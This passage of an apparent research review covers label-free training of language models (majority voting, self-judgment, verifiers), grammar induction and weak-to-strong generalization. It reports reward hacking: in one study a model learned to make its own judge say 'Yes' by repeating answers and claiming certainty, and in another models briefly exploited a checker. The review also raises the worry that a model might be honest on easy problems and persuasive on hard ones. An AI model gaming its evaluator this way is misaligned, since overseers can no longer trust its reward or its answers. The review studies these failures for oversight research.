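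An extreme version of the test used 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers on these problems was right, but accuracy on separate competition questions still improved. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a better general reasoner, but much less useful for getting answers to those 32 problems, since the model had become confident in wrong ones.

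### Label errors that cancel out

Wilson and colleagues offer the strongest argument that wrong votes may do little harm. Each update combines many problems that share the model's parameters, so less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem comes from that problem's own reward. Wrong votes therefore matter mainly if many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

They tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. From the same sampled answers, they calculated the update that majority voting would make and the update that true labels would make. Updates from different problems never point in exactly the same direction, even when both use true labels, so they first compared true-label updates from two halves of the problems. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between these was 0.842, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.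 Replacing one of them with a majority-vote update gave 0.834. After they corrected for noise from the choice of problems, the cosine between the two kinds of update was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

For one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the first batch. The majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the effect of the other problems outweighed that of the wrong label.

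Wilson and colleagues call the part of the update at right angles to the true-label direction misdirection. Relative to the size of the true-label update, it is

R⊥² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong majority answer. For a single problem, s_e is the typical size of the error and s_g is the typical size of the true-label update. The most important quantities are ρ_e, which measures how much the errors share a direction across problems, and ρ_g, which measures the same for the true-label updates.

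Suppose ε is 0.3, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.008, close to the value measured on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If the errors share no direction, R⊥ falls from 0.31 for a batch of 256 problems to 0.04 for a batch of 25,600. If ρ_e is 0.042, R⊥ is 0.64 for the smaller batch and 0.69 for the larger one, so a larger batch doesn't help.

To test the difference, they corrupted true labels in two ways. In the first, they flipped the labels of randomly chosen solutions. In the second, they flipped about the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

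| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by a common rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by a common rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1, and the figure for 30% random flips was too noisy for a confidence interval. Random flips at a rate of 30% make the expected update 60% smaller but do not change its direction. Flipping the same share by a common rule turns the expected update slightly away from the true update.

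This also explains how TTRL could beat the original majority vote. In Wilson and colleagues' own training run, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 difficult test problems. The model never trained on these problems, but after 20 updates the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Wilson and colleagues stress that the result is local, meaning that it compares single updates to a given model. Over 20 updates, training on true labels still helped much more than training on majority votes. It raised the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples from 74.7% to 84.5% on the 500 test problems, while majority voting raised it to 77.2%. Over nine updates that they tracked, the errors also built up slightly faster than they would have if each had been independent.

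The comparison of directions leaves out problems on which all 16 solutions were wrong, which is a more serious limitation for label-free oversight. True labels produce no update on these problems, so there is nothing to compare with, but majority voting can still push the model towards one of the wrong answers. On questions beyond human ability, all of a model's solutions may often be wrong. Wilson and colleagues also expect majority voting to fail when many errors share a source, such as a widespread misconception. EM's errors in grammar induction were systematic too.

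### A shared bias that grows

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why larger sets of problems collapse. In the paper's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. Some parameters each affect only one problem, and one shared parameter moves all the answers towards + or all towards −. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a preference for a particular number or answer format.

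If p is the probability of + and the vote uses three samples, the average push towards + is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose a model gives + a probability of 0.62 on half the problems and gives − the same probability on the other half. The pushes on the shared parameter cancel. If a little sampling noise then shifts every problem towards +, the probability of + rises to 0.65 on the first half, and the probability of − falls to 0.59 on the second. The pushes are now 0.068 towards + and 0.044 towards −, so the shared bias grows. It keeps growing as long as most problems are still undecided. Once the probability of a problem's preferred answer passes about 0.79, a further shift weakens that problem's push and the bias begins to shrink.

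Collapse depends on whether the problems become confident before the bias takes over. With N problems, the parameters for any one problem get only 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter gets all of it. More problems therefore give the bias more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F₀])

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F₀ is the push at the initial level of confidence, and F* is the maximum push, about 0.096. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.62, the critical number was about 536. Above that number, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing, while the reward rose to 0.999.

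Ding then trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, and collapse returned when Ding added the direction back. This is good causal evidence, although only for a tiny network on an artificial task. Predicting collapse was much harder. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

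Ding tried to stop the network from giving one answer to everything by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. That worked, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a different rule that was balanced, confident and unrelated to the task. A developer who watched only for repeated answers would have missed this collapse.

### Whether the two results conflict

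These results mostly describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues measure the direction of an update early in training, when errors on different problems have little in common. Ding describes how a small shared bias can grow over many updates, even if most of the majority answers are correct at first. The slight build-up of errors that Wilson and colleagues found is compatible with the early part of this process. They looked closely at only 20 updates, and their model's answers were already becoming much more random after 15. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 updates, although each update used one-sixteenth as many problems.

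The practical advice does conflict. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, because errors could accumulate if the model keeps returning to the same ones. Ding suggests training in small chunks or starting with problems on which the model is already confident. Experiments by He and colleagues favour Ding's advice on small chunks, since training on 32 problems repeated hundreds of times did not cause collapse and training on 512 problems did. A direct test of Ding's explanation would measure whether the errors share a direction throughout a run that collapses. If they don't, even just before accuracy falls, the explanation is probably wrong for language models.

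### A small share of true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether a few true labels are enough to prevent collapse, using a different label-free reward. The model solves a school mathematics problem, then reads its own solution and answers "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes".

At first, training a model on its own agreement worked about as well as training on true answers, raising accuracy from roughly 30% to more than 90%. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write text that made it output "Yes", such as repeating the final answer many times or stating that its conclusion was the only logical one. Averaging the judgements of four different models did not prevent the drop, because the model found tricks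 that worked on most of them.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judging model the true answer on 10% of problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With answers shown on 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few true answers were enough, since rare large penalties could outweigh frequent small gains. As an invented example, suppose a trick raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which adds 0.04 to the reward. When the judge can detect that the answer is wrong, the probability might fall to 0.001, which lowers the reward by almost 7. Even if this happens on only one problem in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by about 0.07, which is more than the trick adds.

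The checked problems came from the same set as the rest, and the model could not distinguish the ones the judge could check. On tasks that people cannot grade, the true answers would have to come from easier problems. The model might then learn to be honest on easy problems and persuasive on hard ones, and this experiment does not show whether it would.

### Rewards from outside the model

Instead of adding true answers, a developer can base the reward on something other than the model's confidence. He et al. recommend tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the integral of a function can be hard, for example, but a computer can check a proposed answer numerically at a few points. It can also run a program against tests or verify a formal proof line by line. These checks don't become less reliable as the model changes, and confident writing doesn't affect them.

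Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers are combined to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 with 3 × 5 + 9. Two Qwen models wrote solutions and then checked them by following a list of instructions, which included using every number once and calculating the result. Around update 200, the rewards became less accurate as the models started to exploit the checker, but the rewards recovered and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Both models did better than with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model trained to follow instructions improved from about 60% correct to more than 80%, while the model without that training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

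He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single kind of puzzle. The model also checked its own answers in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, where training did collapse. The difference may be that checking a Countdown answer takes only simple arithmetic, while judging the solution to a word problem requires understanding the problem. If so, training avoided collapse because the check was easy, and asking a model to verify its own work is not enough.

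He and colleagues also suggest rewarding the model for predicting existing text. The text is independent of the model, so the model cannot earn a high reward just by agreeing with itself. But this has the same problem as likelihood in grammar induction, because a document doesn't show whether its statements are true.

A mechanical checker also contains human knowledge. Someone has to write the tests for a program or state the theorem to prove, and a wrong solution can pass an incomplete test. The full rules of Countdown fit in a few lines, but nobody knows how to write rules for checking whether a long research report is honest.

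## Comparisons across model capacity, data and scale

In the theory of misspecified models, a more capable model could either narrow or widen the gap between a proxy and the goal. Capability has at least three effects. It gives the model better concepts, so the model is more likely to be able to represent the intended structure. It gives the model more ways to satisfy the proxy, including unintended ones. It also lets training optimise the proxy more strongly, which helps if errors came from poor search but hurts if they came from the proxy itself.

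Researchers make models more capable by adding parameters, hidden categories, data or training time, and few studies change only one of these. Grammar induction gives the most direct evidence of their effects because researchers can score the trees against a treebank at every size.

### Rules that share parameters

In a traditional PCFG, each rule has its own separate probability. Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, compute the probabilities from vectors instead. Each phrase category A has a vector w_A of 256 numbers, and each pair of parts B and C has a vector u_BC and a constant b_BC. The probability that A splits into B and C is

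p(A → B C) = exp(u_BC · w_A + b_BC) / Σ exp(u_B′C′ · w_A + b_B′C′)

where the sum runs over all possible pairs. Every category uses the same pair vectors, so categories with similar vectors split in similar ways, and a sentence that changes the probability of one rule also changes many others.

Training finds a good grammar more easily with this neural PCFG than with a traditional one. Both make the same assumptions about language, and the neural version doesn't have fewer parameters. With 30 phrase categories and 60 word classes, there are 243,000 rules for building phrases, while the neural version's pair vectors alone contain about two million numbers.

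The compound PCFG is a richer model. For each sentence, it draws a random vector that adjusts all the rule probabilities, so distant choices can depend on each other. For example, if the verb is "watched", the noun phrase after it is likely to be a film.

A perplexity of 200 means the model is about as undecided as if it had to choose evenly among 200 words, so lower is better. These are the English results:

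| Grammar | Perplexity (best run) | Average F1 | Best F1 of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probability for each rule | – | below 35 | below 35 |
| Neural PCFG | 252.6 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| Compound PCFG | 196.3 | 55.2 | 60.1 |

The traditional grammar also had a much higher perplexity on its training text, so its search had failed. Better optimisation improved both the likelihood and the trees, which suggests that some of the failures of the 1990s came from the search and not the objective. The compound PCFG further improved both the likelihood and the trees.

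Kim and colleagues also let the grammar choose each word using a neural network's summary of all the words before it. Perplexity fell almost to that of an ordinary neural language model (86.2), but F1 fell to about 25, well below the 39.5 of a parser that always branches to the right. Presumably the network could now predict most words without the tree, so a better tree would have raised the likelihood only slightly.

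In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network grammar, which builds a sentence and its tree together and can base each choice on everything built so far. After training on gold trees, it had a perplexity of 80.6 and an F1 of 71.9. Further training on the sentences alone improved perplexity to 78.3 and raised F1 slightly, to 72.8. This complicates the evidence from models first trained on gold labels, because in the older experiments with taggers and simple grammars, accuracy fell when training continued without labels.

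This fits the idea that misspecification causes the fall, since the newer grammar makes much weaker assumptions. It is only one comparison, though, and Kim and colleagues stopped training based on held-out perplexity, so longer training might still have done harm. The same kind of grammar fails to beat right-branching trees when trained from scratch on this text, so a flexible model can preserve the intended structure even if it can't learn it from scratch.

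A recurrent grammar did better when its training started from the compound PCFG's trees than when it started from scratch. After training on those trees it had an F1 of 58.1, which rose to 66.9 with further training on sentences alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gain may be an ensemble effect, because the method combines the grammar with a second network that proposes trees.

### Thousands of symbols

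Giving a grammar more phrase categories and word classes, together called symbols, also makes it more capable. But the number of possible rules grows with the cube of the number of symbols. With 250 phrase categories and 500 word classes, there are about 140 million possible rules for building phrases.

Yang, Zhao and Tu (2021), in *PCFGs Can Do Better*, avoid storing them all by adding an intermediate choice r:

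p(A → B C) = Σ_r p(r | A) p(B | r) p(C | r)

With 500 possible values of r, this takes only 875,000 numbers. On English, increasing the word classes from 60 to 500, with half as many phrase categories in each case, raised average F1 from 51.4 to 57.7. Adding symbols steadily lowered perplexity and tended to raise F1. Most of the gain was in verb phrases, which are usually long. The parser found 48.4% of gold verb phrases, up from 28.9%.

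More symbols were not enough by themselves, since F1 was only about 30 without a neural network to compute the probabilities. The larger grammar also used only tens of its 250 phrase categories when parsing. Some of those corresponded to sensible subtypes, such as company names.

The larger grammar's results in other languages were mixed. It scored 23 points higher than a neural PCFG with 30 phrase categories on Swedish, but about 6 points lower on French and Hebrew. Yang and colleagues chose its settings using English gold trees, which may have favoured English. The two grammars also compute their rules differently, so size isn't the only possible explanation for the differences.

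*Simple Hardware-Efficient PCFGs with Independent Left and Right Productions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) went further by choosing the two parts of a phrase independently once the parent is known. This restriction, which also allowed PCFGs to pass Hsu and colleagues' identifiability test, makes a small grammar worse. With 128 symbols, the simple PCFG had an F1 of 51.1 and a perplexity of 231.7, compared with 56.7 and 181.1 for a neural PCFG of the same size. But the simple PCFG can grow to thousands of symbols on one graphics processor, while the neural PCFG ran out of memory at 256.

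When Chen and colleagues compared their own parsers with earlier ones, they took the scores for 4,096 symbols from Liu and colleagues. Here those scores stand beside other sizes of the same kind of grammar, all trained on likelihood:

| Symbols | Trained by | English F1 | Chinese F1 | French F1 | German F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Liu and colleagues | 51.1 | – | – | – |
| 1,024 | Chen and colleagues | 58.2 | 43.8 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
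| 4,096 | Liu and colleagues | 65.1 | 39.9 | 38.0 | 46.7 |
| 8,192 | Liu and colleagues | 62.9 | 41.2 | 43.3 | 46.9 |

Scores were higher with 4,096 symbols than with 1,024 in English and German, and lower in Chinese and French. I put little weight on these differences because different groups trained the two sizes, with three or four runs each. The Chinese scores at 4,096 symbols had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which is larger than the drop.

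Liu and colleagues report diminishing returns from larger grammars, but their runs show no clear harm from size. Doubling the symbols from 4,096 to 8,192 raised F1 by 5.3 points and lowered perplexity from 380 to 260 in French, but made both measures slightly worse in English. A compound version of the grammar improved in all four languages, by 1.4 to 6.3 points, when it went from 512 to 2,048 symbols. Changing the objective was at least as effective as adding symbols, since Chen and colleagues' SemInfo-trained grammars with 1,024 symbols scored higher than the 4,096-symbol grammar in English, Chinese and French.

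Perplexity and F1 often improve together as grammars grow. Among grammars of the same size, however, likelihood is a poor predictor of which one parses best, so something else must explain the differences in F1 between those runs.

### Equally good grammars with different trees

Park and Kim (2024), in *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, attribute two problems to the likelihood objective, one of which is that grammars with the same likelihood can give different trees the highest probability for the same sentence.

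They prove this for a grammar with a single word class, T. Suppose a phrase A can split into a two-word phrase B followed by a word with probability 0.6, or into a word followed by B with probability 0.2. For "the old senator", the first rule groups "the old" and the second groups "old senator". The probability of the sentence depends only on the sum of the two rule probabilities, 0.8, so swapping them leaves the likelihood of every sentence the same but reverses which tree is more probable.

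With several word classes, this exact tie need not occur, because the grammar can treat determiners and nouns differently. Park and Kim offer indirect evidence about that case. They trained a later relative of Yang and colleagues' grammar, with 4,500 phrase categories, from 32 random starting points. Likelihood and F1 were almost uncorrelated across the runs. F1 averaged 57.4, with a standard deviation of 6.0, and the best run reached 66.8. This result is consistent with many equally good optima but, like the earlier low correlations, it is also consistent with the runs reaching different local peaks.

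The other problem is a bias towards using few rules. If a tree uses one rule four times, that rule can have a probability of 1, so the four steps together can also have a probability of 1. If the tree uses four different rules for the same category, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the four steps together have a probability of at most 1/256. Likelihood therefore favours repetition, as it favoured the chain analysis of "the old senator" in the DMV.

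Park and Kim counted the distinct rules in each tree for grammars with 5, 15 and 30 phrase categories. The learned trees used fewer distinct rules than the gold trees, although the comparison is inexact because the gold trees are not limited to two-way splits. Grammars of the same size used more distinct rules after a change to the training, so lack of capacity did not cause the low counts. In the grammar with 5 categories, the change reduced the three most common rules' share of all rule uses from 46.1% to 38.7%.

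The change, which Park and Kim call parse-focusing, gives each sentence a few preferred trees. These trees come from three different unsupervised parsers already trained on the same text. During training, a phrase that c of the parsers produce gets a weight proportional to e^c. A phrase that all three produce therefore has about 20 times the weight of one that none of them produces, but every phrase remains possible.

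| Phrase categories | F1 with ordinary training | F1 with parse-focusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 0.1 |
| 5 | 41.6 ± 9.6 | 60.4 ± 1.9 |
| 15 | 43.2 ± 0.8 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| 30 | 51.2 ± 3.1 | 67.4 ± 0.9 |
| 250 | 54.3 ± 3.9 | 69.7 ± 0.9 |
| 4,500 | 57.4 ± 6.0 | 69.6 ± 0.7 |

The ± figures are standard deviations. With parse-focusing, a grammar with 30 categories scores ten points higher than an ordinary one with 4,500. Park and Kim say the spread between runs grows with the number of symbols. In the table, this holds from 15 categories upwards, but the spread is largest at 5.

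The best evidence that likelihood does not determine the trees comes from experiments that took the preferred trees from one parser at a time. With trees from a grammar that also tracks individual words, the new grammar had an average negative log-likelihood of 111.5 and an F1 of 64.7. With trees from the neural parser DIORA, the figures were 111.6 and 50.0. The two grammars fit the text about equally well, but their F1 scores differ by almost 15 points. Results varied little between runs even when the preferred trees were random or all branched to the right, so parse-focusing makes results consistent whether or not the trees are good.

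Park and Kim argue that different parsers have different biases, which partly cancel and leave the structure the data support. Three different parsers gave an F1 of 69.7, and two runs of the best single kind gave 68.6, so most of the gain doesn't depend on mixing kinds. The method was best in seven of ten languages, but in Swedish it scored 33.4 and the ordinary large grammar scored 40.0. It uses no gold trees in training, though the main combination of parsers was the one that did best in English. A mistake that all the parsers share would gain weight, as it would when a language model's samples agree on it.

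### Language models and human readers

Large language models have no explicit trees to score, so researchers look for signs of structure in their predictions. One test is whether a model gives "the senators near the assistant are old" a higher probability than the same sentence with "is". The nearest noun, "assistant", is singular, so the model has to link the verb to the more distant "senators", which is the link a parse tree would show.

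Kim and colleagues used a set of such pairs, on which guessing gets 50%. An ordinary recurrent language model got 60.9% right. A recurrent grammar trained on the compound PCFG's trees got 70.0%, despite a slightly worse perplexity (89.8 compared with 86.2). The compound PCFG itself got only 50.7%, although its trees were fairly good. Better prediction, better trees and better agreement therefore don't always go together. A model that draws phrases much as a linguist would can still fail this test, and a model can pass it without representing those phrases.

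Reading times provide another kind of evidence, since people tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. Researchers measure this difficulty by surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), which is 1 bit for a word with probability 1/2 and about 10 bits for one with probability 1/1,000. Several earlier studies had found that surprisals from better language models matched reading times more closely.

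Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for larger models. They tested 17 transformers from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, and measured how much each model's surprisals improved a statistical prediction of reading time that already used simple features such as word length. The reading times came from 181 people reading stories and 10 reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the improvement shrank with each increase in model size, although larger models generally predicted the text better.

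The larger the model, the more it underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names. This may be because larger models learned enough from their training text to predict names that still slow human readers down. Oh and Schuler also cite work in which GPT-2, one of the model families they tested, failed to account for how much people slow down at the main verb of a deeply embedded sentence such as "The senator the lawyer Mary met advised resigned".

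In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) varied model size and the amount of training data separately. Most models of contemporary size matched reading times best after about two billion tokens, then diverged from human expectations as training continued. The amount of data seems to be the main cause of this divergence, though Oh finds that a model also needs a certain capacity to match human readers well.

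The worse fit to reading times does not show that larger models have worse syntax. A model that knows enough about politics to predict a senator's surname better than human readers do would fit their reading times less well, even if its grammar were perfect. In label-free oversight, moving away from human expectations might even be desirable, since the designer wants correct answers to questions people get wrong. The result is more useful as a warning about extrapolation. Among weaker models, better prediction went with a closer match to human readers, but the trend reversed in larger models.

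### Learning from a weaker model

Weak-to-strong training, a term from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), is more directly connected to oversight. A strong pretrained model, the student, learns from labels produced by a weaker model, the teacher. The teacher stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. Researchers hope the weak labels will draw out abilities the student already has, so that it outperforms its teacher.

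*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives bounds on how well a strong student model can learn from a weaker teacher, and reports experiments on language models and smaller networks. For classification, the main limits come from the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The student also should not be trained for too long, because it then fits the teacher's mistakes. For predicting quantities, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree.

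A simple case with squared error shows why disagreement can be a good sign, and what happens as the student grows. Suppose the student can learn any weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and the true answers are one such sum. The teacher's error then has a part that the student's features can reproduce and a part that they cannot. The student that fits the teacher most closely drops the part it cannot reproduce:

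student's error = teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement between teacher and student is 0.12, the student's error is 0.18. If more features let the student reproduce all but 0.05 of the teacher's error, the student's error rises to 0.25. A student that can copy the teacher perfectly has the same error as the teacher, 0.30.

The extra features help if the smaller student could not represent the true answers. Greater capability can therefore help or hurt within the same model, depending on whether the new features capture the true pattern or the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training early may help if the student learns the true pattern before the mistakes, which seems more likely when pretraining has already made that pattern easy to use.

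### Separating the three effects

Most of these studies bear on more than one effect of capability, but each is most informative about one of them:

| Effect of capability | Evidence that it narrows the gap | Evidence that it widens the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Better stock of concepts | Recurrent grammars kept the gold structure (Kim and colleagues); more symbols helped in English (Yang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | Larger models predict names that slow human readers down (Oh and Schuler) |
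| More ways to satisfy the proxy | – | Equally likely grammars had very different trees (Park and Kim); predicting words from earlier words ruined the trees (Kim and colleagues) |
| Stronger optimisation of the proxy | Sharing parameters improved both likelihood and trees (Kim and colleagues) | Overtraining fits a weak teacher's mistakes (*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*); longer training moved predictions away from human readers (Oh) |

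Model size alone is a poor measure of capacity, data or scale. He et al. found that larger models were often less stable under majority voting, while models with better preparation stayed stable longer.

A comparison by Rahman and colleagues comes closer to isolating the stock of concepts. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models with the same architecture on eight mathematics problems. One had been pretrained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. That model's reward kept rising for 302 updates, compared with 170 for the other. By the time their rewards levelled off, the model with the extra text had gained 18.7 points on a set of competition problems and 10.5 on science questions, while the other had gained 12.7 and 7.0. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the model without the extra text gained slightly more.

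A Llama model with twice as many parameters reached its maximum reward after only 55 updates and gained less on all three tests. It may have had less to gain because it had already been trained to follow instructions. The eight problems came with correct answers, so this experiment tested training with few labels rather than none. Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the correct answers in larger training sets with wrong ones. The Llama model's training reward rose in much the same way however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers.

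Whether the written steps of a solution supported its final answer was a better predictor of which models would learn something general than the variety of their answers, although the reward never measured this support. Variety did not predict which models would generalize, and the Llama models gave more varied answers than the Qwen models throughout training.
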